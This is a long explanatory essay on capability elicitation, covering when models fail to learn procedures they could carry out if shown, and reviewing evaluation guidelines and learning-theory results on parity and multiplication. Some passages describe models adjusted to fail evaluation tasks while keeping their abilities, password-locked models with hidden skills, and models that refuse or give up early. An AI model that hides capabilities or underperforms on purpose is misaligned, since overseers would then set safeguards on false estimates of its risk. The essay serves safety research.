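# When learning a skill is harder than using it, and what that means for capability elicitation

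## Using a skill, acquiring it, and eliciting it

Acquiring a skill can be much harder than using it. Long division is an example. To divide 20,957 by 7, a pupil works out how many times 7 goes into 20 (twice, with 6 left over), brings down the next digit to make 69, and divides again (nine times, with 6 left over). Repeating this with 65 and 27 gives 2,993 with a remainder of 6. Each step requires only the seven times table and subtraction. Most ten-year-olds can follow the method after some lessons, but hardly any would invent it. Seeing many problems with only their final answers would not help them much, because an answer reveals little about the steps that produced it.

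Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can show a similar gap. A model can sometimes carry out a procedure that it did not find when it was trained only on whether its final answers were right. When does this kind of training fail to teach a model a procedure that it can carry out once shown how? And do safety tests that measure only what a model already does give wrong estimates of what it could do after being shown?

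Using a skill here means producing correct results with a procedure that the model already has or has just been given. Acquiring a skill means gaining the procedure, through training or the model's own search. A model that did not acquire a skill under one training method may still acquire it under another, so a failure to learn the skill does not show that the model could not learn it.

### How a language model is trained

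A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The model acquires many skills at this stage that nobody chose to teach it. In use, the model starts from the text it receives, called a prompt, and produces its reply one token at a time. On harder problems it often writes intermediate steps before the answer, called a chain of thought, which help it roughly as scrap paper helps a pupil.

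Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a chosen task. One common form trains the model to reproduce demonstrations, which are worked solutions. A demonstration can also go into the prompt, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

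Fine-tuning and RL can each provide either outcome supervision or step supervision. Under outcome supervision, the model learns only whether its final answer is right, or what the right final answer is ("2,993 remainder 6" for the division above). Under step supervision, the training also shows or grades the intermediate steps, here the 20, the 69, the 65 and the 27. Fine-tuning examples may contain only final answers, and an RL scoring rule may grade each line of working.

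The choice of training method also doesn't settle whether a model has gained anything new. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) object to the common view that fine-tuning on demonstrations only imitates while RL discovers. Demonstrations can contain solutions that the model would almost never have produced. RL usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Li and Liu show that, at the optimum under this penalty, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(R/β), where R is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. If a right answer has a reward of 1, a wrong one has a reward of 0, and β is 0.2, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 148. A model that was right one time in a hundred is then right about 60 per cent of the time, which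 looks like a new skill, but a model that was right one time in a million is still wrong more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

Li and Liu use "elicitation" only for training that makes behaviour already within practical reach more reliable, and "creation" for training that brings new behaviour within reach. An answer is within practical reach if it turns up within a realistic budget of attempts, search and training. The qualifier "practical" is needed because a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any string of tokens, so strictly speaking nearly every model can produce nearly every answer.

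### What elicitation and capability evaluations are for

People who test models for safety use "elicitation" more broadly, to mean any prompting, tools or training that brings out a model's best performance. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments for companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, defines it as technical work to enhance a model systematically, so that a measurement covers the full range of what the model can likely attain. The Code's list of capabilities that may create serious risk includes cyberattack skills, weapons skills and the ability "to adaptively learn new tasks".

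A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, and developers and governments use the results to decide on release and safeguards. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* breaks such an evaluation into four steps. The developer picks a measure of risk, for example how many hidden flaws a model might plant in a company's code in a month. The developer then builds a test task that resembles the dangerous one, pushes the model's performance on it as high as possible, and extrapolates from the score to the risk. The result is meant to be an upper bound on the risk. If the developer fails to bring out the model's best performance on the test task, the bound is too low, and the developer may release something more dangerous than the score suggests.

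That is why evaluators do more than test the model as they receive it. METR (2024), an organisation that tests advanced models, gives three reasons in its guidelines on elicitation. Someone may steal the model, or download it if its developer publishes the parameters, and then train it further. Even without access to the parameters, many users will try prompts and tools that no tester thought of. A developer could also have adjusted the model to fail the specific tasks in the test while keeping the underlying abilities.

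### Four reasons for a failed test

A wrong answer can have several causes, which call for different remedies. For example, someone might ask how many complete weeks and remaining days have passed since the first Moon landing on 20 July 1969. On 5 December 2026, the interval is 20,957 days, so the right answer is 2,993 weeks and 6 days.

The model may lack the method. For example, if it has no method for dividing a five-digit number, it writes down an answer of plausible size. Encouragement will not change this. Somebody has to teach the model the method, or the model has to find it.

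A model may have the procedure but not use it. It may give a rough figure without working through the steps, recommend an online date calculator, or reply that it cannot do arithmetic. METR describes many such failures, including refusals, "laziness" (doing part of a task and suggesting that someone else finish it) and giving up with plenty of budget left. A different prompt or a little fine-tuning often fixes them.

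A model may use the right procedure and still make a mistake. For example, it may set out a long division correctly but write 5 as the result of 69 minus 63. Such mistakes matter more in longer tasks. If a model gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it has about an 82 per cent chance of completing ten steps without a mistake, but only about a 13 per cent chance of completing a hundred. A tester who looked only at the hundred-step score might well conclude that the model didn't know how to do the task.

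The model may instead lack a fact or a tool. For example, parameters fixed months ago cannot contain today's date, and skill at arithmetic will not supply it. Stating the date in the prompt or giving the model access to a clock solves the problem.

All four produce the same score. To tell them apart, a tester has to read the model's working, supply the date, ask for the steps, change the numbers and run the question many times. METR's guidelines recommend a similar approach. METR calls a failure "spurious" if a small fix would correct it across practically all tasks, as with refusals or ignorance of the current date, and advises evaluators to fix it or count the run as a success. It calls a failure "real" if it has no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. Evaluators should try to correct real failures on a set of practice tasks, but leave them uncorrected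 if they reappear in the final test. Another class covers fixes that help on some tasks and hurt performance on others. METR describes these recommendations as informed guesses and had not confirmed by experiment that the classes are valid.

### Exhibiting a capability and possessing it

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives a brief informal account of the difference between having a capability and using it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that "doesn't itself effectively provide the capability in question". In the paper's example, translating single words from French into English, a prompt asking the model to imitate a professional translator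 is reasonable, but one that includes a French-English dictionary is not.

Under this definition, one good prompt is enough to show that a model has a capability, but no number of failed prompts can rule it out, because a better one may exist. This asymmetry matters for safety. If a working prompt exists but the developer or auditor does not know it, Greenblatt and colleagues call the capability *hidden* from that party. They built models with deliberately hidden skills to test elicitation methods. They also note that the definition covers only what a person could get out of a model through prompts, not what someone with access to the parameters could bring out with a little fine-tuning.

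The definition depends on the word "reasonable", which is hard to apply when a prompt shows a model how to do something. Suppose five prompts for dividing 20,957 by 7 each give more help than the last. The first asks the model to work carefully, the second tells it to use long division, the third explains the method in general terms, the fourth adds a worked example with other numbers, and the fifth contains the complete working for 20,957 and 7. Asking for care is clearly reasonable and including the complete working is clearly not, but explaining the method is harder to classify. Unlike the dictionary, which contains every answer the test could ask for, an explanation of long division contains none. The model still has to multiply, subtract and keep its place, and a weaker model given the same explanation would fail. But if the model had no method for large divisions, the explanation supplied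 exactly what it lacked. Whether the explanation "provides the capability" depends on whether the tester meant dividing unaided or dividing after instruction, which the definition doesn't specify.

METR's guidelines give evaluators a rule they can at least apply. Evaluators may put advice in every prompt if it would help on every task, but if the model fails because it lacked a hint specific to one task, that counts as a real failure. The rule therefore allows "check your work" but not the explanation of long division. However, it depends on how widely a hint applies, not on how much the hint gives away.

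Training raises the same difficulty. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) observe in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent capability and an absent one can look identical before fine-tuning, and that scores may climb with more data in both cases. The difference matters because people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent capability, whereas teaching a new one takes more information. The paper proposes measuring that information. For each training example in order, the method records how surprising the correct answer is to the model just before it trains on that example, then subtracts the finished model's average surprise on fresh examples. The sum of these differences, in bits, estimates how much usable structure training has written into the parameters. It does not give a simple cut-off between the two cases, because the paper also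 shows that a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about the rule behind the data, much as watching one complete long division can for a pupil. The sum also misses any explanation placed in the prompt, since a prompt does not change the parameters.

### Reliable success if the model tried

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) start from the ordinary meaning of "can". An old proposal in philosophy holds that a person can do something if she would do it were she to try. Harding and Sharadin adapt this to models. A model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions (a prompt, a sampling method, surrounding software), its output reliably succeeds across test questions when the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at the task.

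They call this "trying", without committing to the view that models have intentions. Their behavioural test for it requires the output to change when a relevant part of the input changes, and to stay the same when an irrelevant part changes. Suppose someone asks a model for 23 + 34 and gets 57. If the model is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but rephrasing the question as "the sum of" 23 and 34 should not. A model instructed to reply 57 to every question gives the right answer but fails the first requirement. The test similarly rules out answers memorised from the training data, because they do not carry over to unseen questions.

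The account also handles three of the four reasons for failure. An answer that was not an attempt at the division does not count against the capability, because the tester discards outputs that were not directed at the task. Slips do count, because they make success less reliable. A missing date is a defect in the background conditions, and the tester can try other conditions.

The two accounts differ when a model lacks a procedure. Suppose a model fails every five-digit division unaided but gets nearly all of them right when its prompt explains the method. For Greenblatt and colleagues, whether the model can divide depends on whether that prompt is reasonable. For Harding and Sharadin, one favourable set of conditions is enough, and the model's answers vary with the numbers but not with the wording, so the model seems able to divide.

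However, the prompt with the dictionary also seems to pass, since the answer changes with the French word but not with the phrasing of the request. Harding and Sharadin anticipate prompts designed so that the model only repeats what the user put there, and reply that such a model is not trying to do the task. Another change to the input supports their reply in this case. If the dictionary is altered to list *chien* as "cat", a model that is translating should still answer "dog", because the question is still how to translate *chien*, while a model that answers "cat" was looking words up.

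But a model that relies on a written explanation of long division does badly on the same strict test. Suppose one line is changed so that the explanation says to drop each remainder instead of carrying it forward. A model that already knew long division might notice the mistake, but one that depends on the explanation will repeat it. By the strict test, that model was following instructions and not dividing, and the same was probably true of every child in a first lesson.

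Harding and Sharadin's account allows a milder verdict, because they consider only changes to the input that the model could encounter in actual use. If the model's users will always have a correct explanation available, the corrupted page is irrelevant and the model can divide in that setting. This answer seems more useful for safety testing, since it depends on who will use the model and what they will be able to tell it rather than on the meaning of "capability". The European Code takes a similar approach. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), it requires elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misusers, some of whom will have the manual.

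## Mathematical results on skills that are easy to carry out and hard to learn

Cryptography gives a clear proof that a skill can be easy to use and hard to learn. A pseudorandom function family is a collection of functions, one for each value of a secret key, that anyone with the key can compute quickly. Someone without the key can choose inputs and see the outputs, but no feasible amount of computing will tell them whether those outputs came from the keyed function or from coin flips. Leslie Valiant pointed out in 1984 that nobody could efficiently learn such functions from examples, as Servedio (2025) recounts in the survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*.

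Suppose a fast learning program could study examples of a keyed function and then predict its output on new inputs. An attacker could run the program on an unknown function and compare its predictions with a few fresh examples. The predictions would be accurate if the function had a key and no better than guessing if it was random, so the attacker could tell which it was. That would break the cryptography, so if the cryptography is sound, no such learning program exists. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length (polynomial time). Trying every key is not fast, because each extra bit doubles the work.

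The examples do contain enough information. Servedio gives a standard bound for any finite collection of N rules. A rule from the collection that fits (1/ε)(ln N + ln(1/δ)) random examples has an error rate of at most ε on new examples, except with probability δ. For a 128-bit key, N is 2^128. If ε and δ are both 0.01, about 9,300 examples are enough, and any key that fits them all will almost certainly predict at least 99 per cent of new outputs. But finding that key by trial could take 3.4 × 10^38 attempts, even though a person who cannot compute the function lacks only those 16 bytes.

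The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which nobody has proved. The assumption would be false if P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Cryptographers also designed these functions to be unpredictable. So the result shows that a skill can be harder to acquire than to use, but not that this is true of any particular useful skill.

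### Ten hidden positions among fifty

A second example, which needs no cryptography, is a parity function. The input is a string of 50 bits, and the output is the exclusive-or of the bits in ten of the positions, which is 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. The learner does not know which ten positions matter, and there are 10,272,278,170 ways to choose them. Someone who knows the positions needs only nine operations to compute the output, each combining two bits.

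Guessing a set and then improving it does not work, because every guess scores 50 per cent until the whole set is correct. Suppose a guess includes nine of the ten correct positions and one wrong one. It gives the wrong answer whenever the wrong position and the missing position hold different bits, which happens half the time on random inputs. A guess with no correct positions is also right half the time.

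A version of the same problem arises in training neural networks. Training adjusts a network's parameters by following the gradient, which measures how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) calculates how much the gradient depends on which positions are hidden. For fixed parameters, the variance of the gradient across all possible hidden sets is at most G²/2^d, where d is the number of input bits and G measures how sensitive the network's output is to its parameters. With 50 input bits, the gradient typically differs from its average by no more than G/2^25, or about one 33-millionth of G. Rounding errors and the randomness of a limited sample easily swamp a difference that small, so training follows almost the same path whichever set is hidden. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited*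 (2025) concludes more generally that if the target function varies a great deal but the gradient hardly does, the result of training probably doesn't depend on the target, so training is unlikely to find it.

Suppose that each example also shows the running result. If the first four hidden positions hold 1, 0, 1 and 1, the running results are 1 (from 1 and 0), then 0 (from 1 and 1), then 1 (from 0 and 1). The learner still doesn't know the positions, but each result depends on only two bits. The first result could come from any of 1,225 pairs of positions. Each later result combines the previous one with a single new position, which leaves at most 48 candidates. The learner therefore considers at most 1,581 candidates in total instead of ten billion, and it can confirm each step before starting the next.

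### Learners that need only the answers

Some learners that see only answers can still learn parity easily. A learner can treat each position as an unknown that equals 1 if the position is in the hidden set and 0 otherwise. Each example is then a linear equation in 50 unknowns, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. About 50 independent equations determine the set, and Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for solving simultaneous equations, finds it quickly.

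The number of examples and the amount of computation must therefore be considered separately. The table gives figures for a learner with at least a 99 per cent chance of finding the ten positions from random, error-free examples.

| Method | Training data | Examples | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every set of ten | Answers only | About 40 | Up to 10,272,278,170 sets |
| Gaussian elimination | Answers only | About 60 | Roughly 100,000 operations on single bits |
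| Find one step at a time | Answers and running results | About 20 | At most 1,581 candidates |

A modern computer could check ten billion sets. But with 100 hidden positions among 500, the number of sets has 108 digits, while elimination remains easy.

Gradient training fails to learn parities because of how it uses the examples. Servedio describes a model of learning, introduced by Michael Kearns, in which the learner receives only approximate averages over the examples. No efficient learner of this kind can learn parities, and the proof needs no unproven assumption. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that training with approximate gradients fits this model. Gaussian elimination does not, because it uses every example exactly. But elimination fails if a fixed fraction of the answers are wrong at random, and the best algorithm known for that case takes time that grows almost exponentially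 with the length of the input. Servedio reports a common belief that no polynomial-time method exists.

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that a neural network can learn parities from answers in polynomial time if training uses small enough batches of examples and starts from carefully constructed parameters. The construction does not depend on which positions are hidden. Ordinary training runs do not start this way, but the result means that the failure to learn parity is a limit of particular training methods rather than of neural networks in general.

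### What the intermediate steps make learnable

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proved that training with intermediate steps succeeds for a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary forward. Earlier theory had mostly shown only that training could fail without such steps. In training, the network receives the input, the correct intermediate results and the answer. In testing, it receives only the input and has to build on its own intermediate results.

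A mistake in an early step could cause errors in later ones. Wies and colleagues show that the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the separate steps, each measured with correct earlier results supplied. For example, if each of fifteen steps has an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the final answer is wrong at most 1.5 per cent of the time.

The theorem has two main conditions. The number of steps must grow only polynomially with the length of the input, and each step must depend on a small, fixed number of input bits or earlier results. The second condition matters because the training resources needed in the proof grow exponentially with the number of bits that a step combines, so a step that combined half the input would need resources exponential in the input length. If both conditions hold and the training data include every intermediate result, the network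 size, the number of examples and the number of training updates all stay polynomial.

These conditions cover a large class of tasks. Any yes/no function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time can be written as a circuit of logic gates with a few inputs each, and treating each gate's output as a step makes the function learnable. This includes the pseudorandom functions with secret keys, because a complete record of the computation reveals what the outputs hide. Producing that record requires knowing the key.

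Wies and colleagues also tested parity on a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, of the same size as the 2018 model BERT-base. Inputs ranged from 8 to 256 bits, and the network had to compute the parity of a hidden set of half the bits. The intermediate results were parities of pairs of bits in this set, then of pairs of pairs, and so on. When training without these results, the researchers extended it from 100,000 updates to 300,000 for 16-bit inputs and two million for 18-bit inputs. At 32 bits, where there are about 600 million possible sets, the network had learned nothing after more than two million updates. With the intermediate results, it learned the task easily. A standard network with standard training therefore has this difficulty even with quite short inputs, although many more updates might have led to success.

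Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, brought the theory closer to this experiment by proving that a one-layer Transformer can learn a parity in a single gradient update if training supplies the intermediate parities. Without that supervision, any gradient method with finite precision needs many updates. They also found that a model that has to generate the whole chain itself during training can still learn efficiently if additional data allow it to check its intermediate steps.

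### How many examples a long chain requires

A chain of thought may run to thousands of tokens. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) sets up a framework for studying whether longer chains need more training examples. In this framework, a fixed rule takes a string and adds one token to the end. The rule is applied repeatedly for T steps, and the last token is the answer. The learner's training examples pair each input with either the last token alone (outcome supervision) or all T tokens (step supervision). The learner is then tested on predicting the last token for new inputs.

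The number of examples needed to learn a rule depends on how varied the possible rules are. This variety is usually measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a collection of yes/no rules can label in every possible way. Parities on 50 bits have a VC dimension of 50. For example, there are fifty inputs that contain a single 1, and a parity labels each of them 1 exactly when the position of that 1 is in the hidden set. Every possible labelling of these inputs therefore corresponds to some hidden set.

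For tokens that are either 0 or 1, Joshi and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed under outcome supervision grows at most in proportion to T times the VC dimension of the one-step rules, and that some collections of rules require this many. Their bound for step supervision grew only with the logarithm of T. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) then proved in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* that the number of examples needed under step supervision does not depend on T if the VC dimension of the one-step rules is finite.

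An example adapted from their proof shows why. A hidden sequence of bits begins with 1,000 zeros and continues unpredictably. Given the first k bits, the rule writes bit k + 1. Suppose T is 1,000 and each input consists of between 1 and 1,000 zeros. For an input of k zeros, the answer after 1,000 steps is bit k + 1,000. Each input length therefore gives a different unknown bit, and twenty examples with answers only can reveal at most twenty of the thousand. A full chain also includes every bit written on the way to the answer, so a chain that starts from 950 zeros shows the first 950 unknown bits. Among twenty random inputs, the longest will on average contain about 95 per cent of the maximum number of zeros, so twenty chains reveal about 95 per cent of the unknown bits. That percentage would be about the same for chains of a million steps.

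In this example, the number of examples needed under outcome supervision grows in proportion to T. Hanneke and colleagues obtained slower growth by allowing only some positions in the sequence to vary, and they proved that nearly any rate between constant and linear can occur, including the square root or the logarithm of T. The precise condition is that the rate never decreases and that its value for T₁ + T₂ steps never exceeds the sum of its values for T₁ and T₂. So the length of a chain does not by itself determine how many extra examples are needed when the steps are hidden. For some collections of rules the number is negligible, while for others a chain a thousand times longer needs about a thousand times as many examples.

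These results depend on the VC dimension being finite. Hanneke and colleagues constructed a collection of rules with infinite VC dimension that is trivial to learn from answers alone when T is even, but impossible to learn when T is odd, including when the learner sees every step.

*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, November 2026) presents a simple method that needs the smallest possible number of examples, up to a constant factor, when tokens are 0 or 1. A learner would need the same number to predict a single token. The method trains several predictors on random resamples of the data and has them vote on each token. For a 1 per cent chance of failure, it uses 18 predictors for a chain of 1,000 steps and 28 for a chain of a million. It also meets a stricter standard than getting the last token right, because the whole chain must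 be correct. However, it relies on a procedure for finding rules that match all the training chains, and if that procedure is slow, learning will be slow even with few examples.

### Enough examples but too much computation

Joshi and colleagues describe a skill that is harder to learn than to use almost entirely because of the computation that learning requires. The rule multiplies each of the last d bits of a string by a fixed, unknown weight and writes a 1 if the total reaches a threshold. Under outcome supervision, a number of examples proportional to d² is enough to determine the answers, however long the chain is.

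Yet if certain shallow circuits are hard to learn, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn from those examples, or even do reliably better than guessing. The hardness of these circuits follows from standard cryptographic assumptions, such as the difficulty of inverting RSA encryption. The proof shows that applying one threshold rule repeatedly can simulate any of these circuits, so an algorithm that learned the chains quickly could also learn the circuits quickly.

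With the steps shown, each token gives a linear inequality that the weights must satisfy. Linear programming, a standard method for solving large systems of inequalities, finds suitable weights in polynomial time. Joshi and colleagues call this computational gap "perhaps the biggest advantage" of training on chains of thought. Because of this gap, a developer whose outcome supervision has failed cannot assume that more data of the same kind will help, because the existing data may already determine the right procedure, with no practical way to extract it.

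### Teachers who take different steps

These positive results all assume that every demonstration follows the same procedure. Real collections of worked solutions come from textbooks, competitions, online forums and other models, and two correct solutions may share little beyond the answer. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) asked whether a learner still benefits from seeing the steps when they come from several teachers. Each teacher uses a threshold rule of the kind just described and gives correct answers. Learning would be easy with demonstrations from any single teacher that covered the full range of questions.

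Two teachers are enough to make learning hard. In the first setting, each teacher answers a different part of the questions, and the learner knows who wrote each solution. The learner can imitate each teacher on that teacher's own questions, but a new question has no label showing which teacher to imitate. The proof uses one teacher whose steps contain nothing the learner couldn't work out from the answer when the answer is 0, and a second teacher whose steps have the same flaw when the answer is 1. If the first teacher handles all the 0s and the second all the 1s, the learner sees thousands of correct chains that are no more useful than the answers alone. No polynomial-time algorithm can then learn to answer new questions, assuming that certain lattice problems, also used in cryptography, are hard.

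A learner in this setting can still produce one candidate chain in the style of each teacher. With high probability, one candidate will match the chain the assigned teacher would have written, but the learner cannot efficiently tell which. So a model may have a correct procedure among its first few attempts and still be unable to choose the right answer, and a test that credits any successful attempt will measure something different from a test of single answers.

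In the second setting, every teacher answers questions of all kinds, but the learner does not know who wrote which solution. Learning from the mixture is again hard with a slowly growing number of teachers. Sorting the solutions by teacher solves the problem, because a modest set from any one teacher is enough to learn from. A small, consistent set of demonstrations can therefore be more useful than a very large mixed one, even if the mixed set contains no errors.

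Joshi, Magen and colleagues also give a method that succeeds with several teachers. The learner starts with a large set of questions and answers. In each round it chooses a small batch of questions and receives worked solutions to all of them from one teacher, though different rounds may use different teachers. It then combines what it learned across rounds. A more accurate final predictor requires more questions with answers and slightly more rounds, but no more worked solutions per round. The method works because the solutions within each batch are consistent and the learner can concentrate on the questions it still finds difficult.

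### Natural tasks and pretrained models

These theorems do not apply directly to language models because they concern whole families of functions. The learner knows the family and must discover which member it faces, such as which key or which ten positions. Multiplication is a single function, and a program that already contains the algorithm "learns" it from no examples, so a theorem of this type cannot show that multiplication is hard to learn from answers. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given network and training method will learn it.

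The hardness results are also worst-case results. They show that every fast learner fails on some members of the family or some distributions of inputs, but ordinary tasks may be much easier. Servedio's survey gives the example of formulas that test whether an input meets at least one of a list of conditions. For formulas of polynomial size, the fastest known learner that works for every distribution of inputs takes time that grows roughly as 2 to the power of the cube root of the input length. A far faster algorithm exists when all inputs are equally likely. Joshi, Magen and colleagues acknowledge the common criticism that distribution-free hardness results do not reflect practical difficulty, and reply that such results can guide the search for more realistic assumptions. They also note that Transformers are not efficiently learnable in the worst case. Developers still train them successfully,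 so a worst-case theorem is weak evidence that a particular training run will fail.

Wies and colleagues say it remains unclear which tasks need intermediate steps. Their theorem also requires all the intermediate results, and they leave open whether a few would give a similar advantage for parity. Textbook solutions typically skip many steps, and expert advice skips most of them.

Pretraining makes the theorems even less directly applicable to language models. The theorems assume a learner that knows only a family of possible rules, but a pretrained model has learned a vast number of procedures and may already have the one it needs, or most of its parts. It may also be able to avoid the hard learning problem. Gradient training on 60 examples of the fifty-bit parity would almost certainly fail, but a model that can write and run code could read the same examples in its prompt, recognise a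 system of linear equations, and solve it by elimination. In that case, the model's tools and knowledge matter more than the difficulty of learning by gradient.

The positive theorems do not carry over to prompts either, because they concern training on demonstrations, not reading an explanation. A written instruction can be much shorter than any set of demonstrations. For example, "Take the exclusive-or of the bits in these ten positions", followed by a list, fully describes the skill. But it only helps a model that can already find the thirty-seventh character of a string and keep track of a running result through nine operations.

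## Training the same network with answers only and with the steps shown

To find out why a network failed to learn a procedure, researchers can train two copies with the same architecture and give them the same test. One copy is trained on final answers only (outcome supervision), and the other is also shown the intermediate steps (step supervision). If the copy shown the steps succeeds, some setting of the parameters carries out the procedure, so the other copy's failure must come from its training rather than a lack of capacity. If both copies fail, the comparison doesn't show whether they had enough capacity.

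Both copies of the network have to be tested in the same way. In the parity experiment by Wies and colleagues, the successful network wrote out its intermediate results during the test, so it had more computation available as well as better training. A stricter comparison makes both copies answer without writing out intermediate results first.

### Multiplication with disappearing steps

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) made this stricter comparison in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, using products of two four-digit numbers. They used a very small Transformer with two layers and four attention heads per layer. At each position in the text, an attention head lets the network draw information from chosen earlier positions. Both copies of the network started from random parameters and trained on the same 80,800 multiplications.

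One copy of the network trained only on questions and answers, while the other began with the steps written out as well. For 8331 × 5015, the steps were 41,655 (8331 × 5), then 83,310 (8331 × 10), then their sum, 124,965, and so on. After each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of the steps, until only the question and answer remained. By the end, both copies had to read two four-digit numbers and write the product directly.

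The copy that started with written steps got every test question right, so the small network had enough capacity for the task. The copy trained only on answers got about 1 per cent right, whether it made 13 passes through the data or 60. A larger network, with 12 layers and eight heads, also got about 1 per cent right when trained only on answers.

### Why the middle digits are difficult

To multiply two numbers, number the digits of each from the right, starting at zero, and call them a₀, a₁ and so on for one number and b₀, b₁ and so on for the other. For output position k, add up every product aᵢbⱼ whose positions i and j sum to k, and then add the carry from the position before. Bai and colleagues write this total as ĉₖ. Its last digit is the output digit, and the rest is the carry:

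output digit = ĉₖ mod 10, carry = ⌊ĉₖ / 10⌋

For 47 × 86, position 0 has the single product 7 × 6 = 42, so the output digit is 2 and the carry is 4. Position 1 has 7 × 8 + 4 × 6 = 80, and adding the carry gives 84, so the digit is 4 and the new carry is 8. Position 2 has 4 × 8 = 32, and adding the carry gives 40, so the digit is 0 and the last carry, 4, becomes the leading digit. The product is 4042.

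When multiplying two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit of the answer from the right depends on ten digit products, and the seventh depends on all sixteen. But a network does not need to recompute all of them for every digit, because ĉₖ contains everything later positions need from earlier ones.

The successful network uses this structure. In its first layer, each head attends to one digit from each number and stores information about their product at the current position. When the network is about to write an output digit, the heads in the second layer read from the positions that hold the relevant products. For the third digit from the right, these are a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, together with the products needed for the carry. Bai and colleagues also found that a simple linear formula could recover ĉₖ from internal activity much more accurately in the successful network than in the one trained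 on answers only. When they changed one input digit at a time, some changes that should have affected the middle output digits had no effect in the network trained on answers only.

The network trained only on answers learned the units, tens and leading digits almost at once, and the hundreds digit later. It never learned the other four. These middle digits were by then the only remaining source of error, so all the gradients came from them, but the error stopped falling. Bai and colleagues conclude that the network had settled in a local optimum, where small changes to the parameters do not reduce the error. It got about 81 per cent of individual digits right, but hardly any complete answers.

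Bai and colleagues then fixed the failure without any written working. They added a small output to two of the second-layer heads and trained it to predict ĉₖ at each position, alongside the usual training on the answer. The same two-layer network reached 99 per cent. They describe this as learning without supervision from a chain of thought, but it is still step supervision, because somebody who knew the algorithm had to calculate the correct ĉₖ for every example. The result does narrow down what the network was missing, since with one number per output digit it learned how to collect the products without being shown.

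The paper's title is broader than its evidence. Bai and colleagues note that Yang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter model to 95 per cent accuracy. They cite this as a sign that scale doesn't help, because accuracy levelled off short of perfect, but the larger model still learned most of what the small network failed to learn. The two models differ in both size and training, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

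### The layout of the numbers

Wei (2026) in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* disputes the explanation that multiplication is hard because it connects distant digits. When long multiplication is done on paper, each step involves only neighbouring digits. The distant connections appear when researchers write both numbers on a single line and require the network to produce each digit in a fixed number of layers.

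Wei instead puts two binary numbers on a grid, where the cell in row i and column j holds the product of bit i of one number and bit j of the other. At each step, the values outside the first column move diagonally towards it, and carries in the first column move down one row. For 3 × 3, the first column starts as 1, 1, 0, 0. It then becomes 1, 2, 1, 0, then 1, 0, 2, 0, and finally 1, 0, 0, 1, which is nine in binary with the lowest bit first. Every change depends only on adjacent cells. A 321-parameter network learned this rule from numbers of two to six bits. When applied repeatedly, the network multiplied correctly in every test, including tests with 4,096-bit numbers.

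However, Wei did not train this network on answers. Each training example paired a grid at some random stage of the calculation with the correct grid one step later. This is very complete step supervision, and the starting grid already contains all the products of single bits. The layout was also not enough by itself, since small Transformers that Wei trained on the same grids in the same way predicted single steps perfectly but failed when they had to repeat the steps on larger grids. The experiments cover only binary numbers, although Wei expects decimal carries to be local too.

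Wei's argument affects the explanation of Bai and colleagues' result more than the result itself. Both copies of their network received the numbers in the same layout, and only the copy trained on steps succeeded. But if the layout causes part of the difficulty, a network might learn from answers alone with a different layout.

In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a six-layer Transformer with 4.8 million parameters on a million four-digit multiplications, giving it only the answers. It got 1 per cent right in the usual format and 89 per cent right with a space between successive digits. Two more runs with spaces reached 80 and 78 per cent, while the format without spaces had only one run.

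A likely reason is that a language model predicts each token from the position just before it. Without spaces, the network must use the same position to represent one digit and compute the next. With a space between the digits, it can use the space's position for the calculation. Another possible explanation is that spaces give the network more positions to compute with, and Satariyan and colleagues did not run experiments to separate the two explanations.

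The researchers checked whether the network had learned to carry. They replaced its internal state at the space before a middle digit with the state from another multiplication that had a different carry but nearly always the same sum of products in that column. In up to 84 per cent of cases, the digit changed to the one the other carry would give, even though a later layer could still have corrected it. The remaining errors were nearly always off by one.

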